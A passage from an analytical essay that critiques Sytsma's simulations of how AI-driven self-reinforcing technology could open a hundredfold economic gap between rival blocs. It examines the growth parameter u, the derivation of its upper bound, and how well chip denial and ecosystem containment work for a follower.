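Sytsma draws u evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws are positive and assume self-reinforcing technology. None of those runs can converge, so at most 37.5 per cent of all runs could be expected to. If all the draws had been negative, roughly 53 to 63 per cent of the runs would have converged instead of 20 to 24 per cent. The length of the head start doesn't affect this share, because Sytsma classifies runs by their coefficients and the head start is not one of them.

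The percentages in the table are therefore not probabilities. Among runs with self-reinforcing technology, about 78 per cent reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If we give self-reinforcement a 10 per cent chance, the same results imply a 13 per cent chance of a hundredfold gap. If we give it a 50 per cent chance, they imply 42 per cent. Sytsma presents the simulations as a map of what could happen, since nobody has measured most of the coefficients.

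The upper limit of 0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma starts from software that doubles every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and assumes automation makes the leader's research four times as fast. This adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year to the leader's growth rate. He then assumes that half of this matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that advantage remains after others copy the leader, which leaves about 0.5. But this figure is the difference between the two growth rates, which is dx/dt. Sytsma uses it as u, which the equation multiplies by x.

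The two uses give very different results. A constant difference of 0.5 a year produces a hundredfold technology lead in about nine years and a 22,000-fold lead in twenty, and that difference ends once the follower automates too. If u is 0.5, a leader that starts 10 per cent ahead has a hundredfold lead after about eight years and a 10⁹¹¹-fold lead after twenty, even without help from deployment. For comparison, Forethought roughly guessed that physical limits leave room for AI software to improve by a factor of 10¹².

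Results like this are possible because the model holds u constant. The earlier equation for growth with copying shows what u should depend on. For small leads,

u = (p − 1)g − c

so a positive u means that the leader has passed the catch-up threshold. In the worked example with p = 1.3 and copying that halved the gap every six months, u starts at −1.18, reaches zero after about four years, and is about 8 when the leader's technology doubles every eight days. No single value describes that path. The starting value is also far outside Sytsma's range. His fastest catch-up halves the technology gap in 2.3 years, because he based the range on how quickly knowledge from ordinary research becomes obsolete.

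Holding u constant also removes every limit on the lead. As the leader approaches a ceiling, its growth rate g falls towards zero, u becomes −c, and copying closes the gap. Even far from a ceiling, the logarithmic gap can't widen faster than the leader's own growth rate, but in Sytsma's equation it widens faster and faster as long as u is positive. He acknowledges that linear equations are an approximation, and notes that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, the lead would settle at a very large but finite size.

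The model doesn't test Davidson's objection about trade either. It has no trade in goods and no third countries that could join the follower, and both economies start out equal. Sytsma's results apply best to two rival blocs of similar size that have already cut most of their ties. They also assume that AI systems do what their operators want.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also asked whether the follower could still change the outcome after falling far behind. He reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows the leader's research and hardware construction. In ecosystem containment, the follower persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI.

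| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

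When technology was self-reinforcing, late intervention rarely worked, and where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial usually succeeded when technology was not self-reinforcing.

Much of this contrast follows from how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Weak, medium and strong denial lower u by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, which turns 4, 8 and 12 per cent of the positive values in his range negative. Denial worked in a similar share of runs, at 3, 6 and 12 per cent. Containment doesn't change u. A real policy could have a larger effect. If p were 1.3 and a chip shortage cut the leader's growth rate from 2 a year to 1, u would fall by 0.3, five times as much as under strong denial. Whether a follower could cause such a shortage depends on who makes the chips and the machines used to produce them, which the model leaves out.

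Acting earlier helped the follower, and strong denial at the earliest point Sytsma tested prevented about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases. Earlier action helped partly because he counts success over a fixed period. The logarithmic gap must grow 6.6-fold for a twofold lead to become a hundredfold one, but only 2.9-fold for a fivefold lead to do so, so an early slowdown has longer to take effect. His equations contain no point of no return, because once the head start has faded, doubling every gap doubles the speed at which the gaps change. If copying has a maximum speed, as in the logistic model, there is a point of no return, and a follower that waits would lose more than these simulations suggest.
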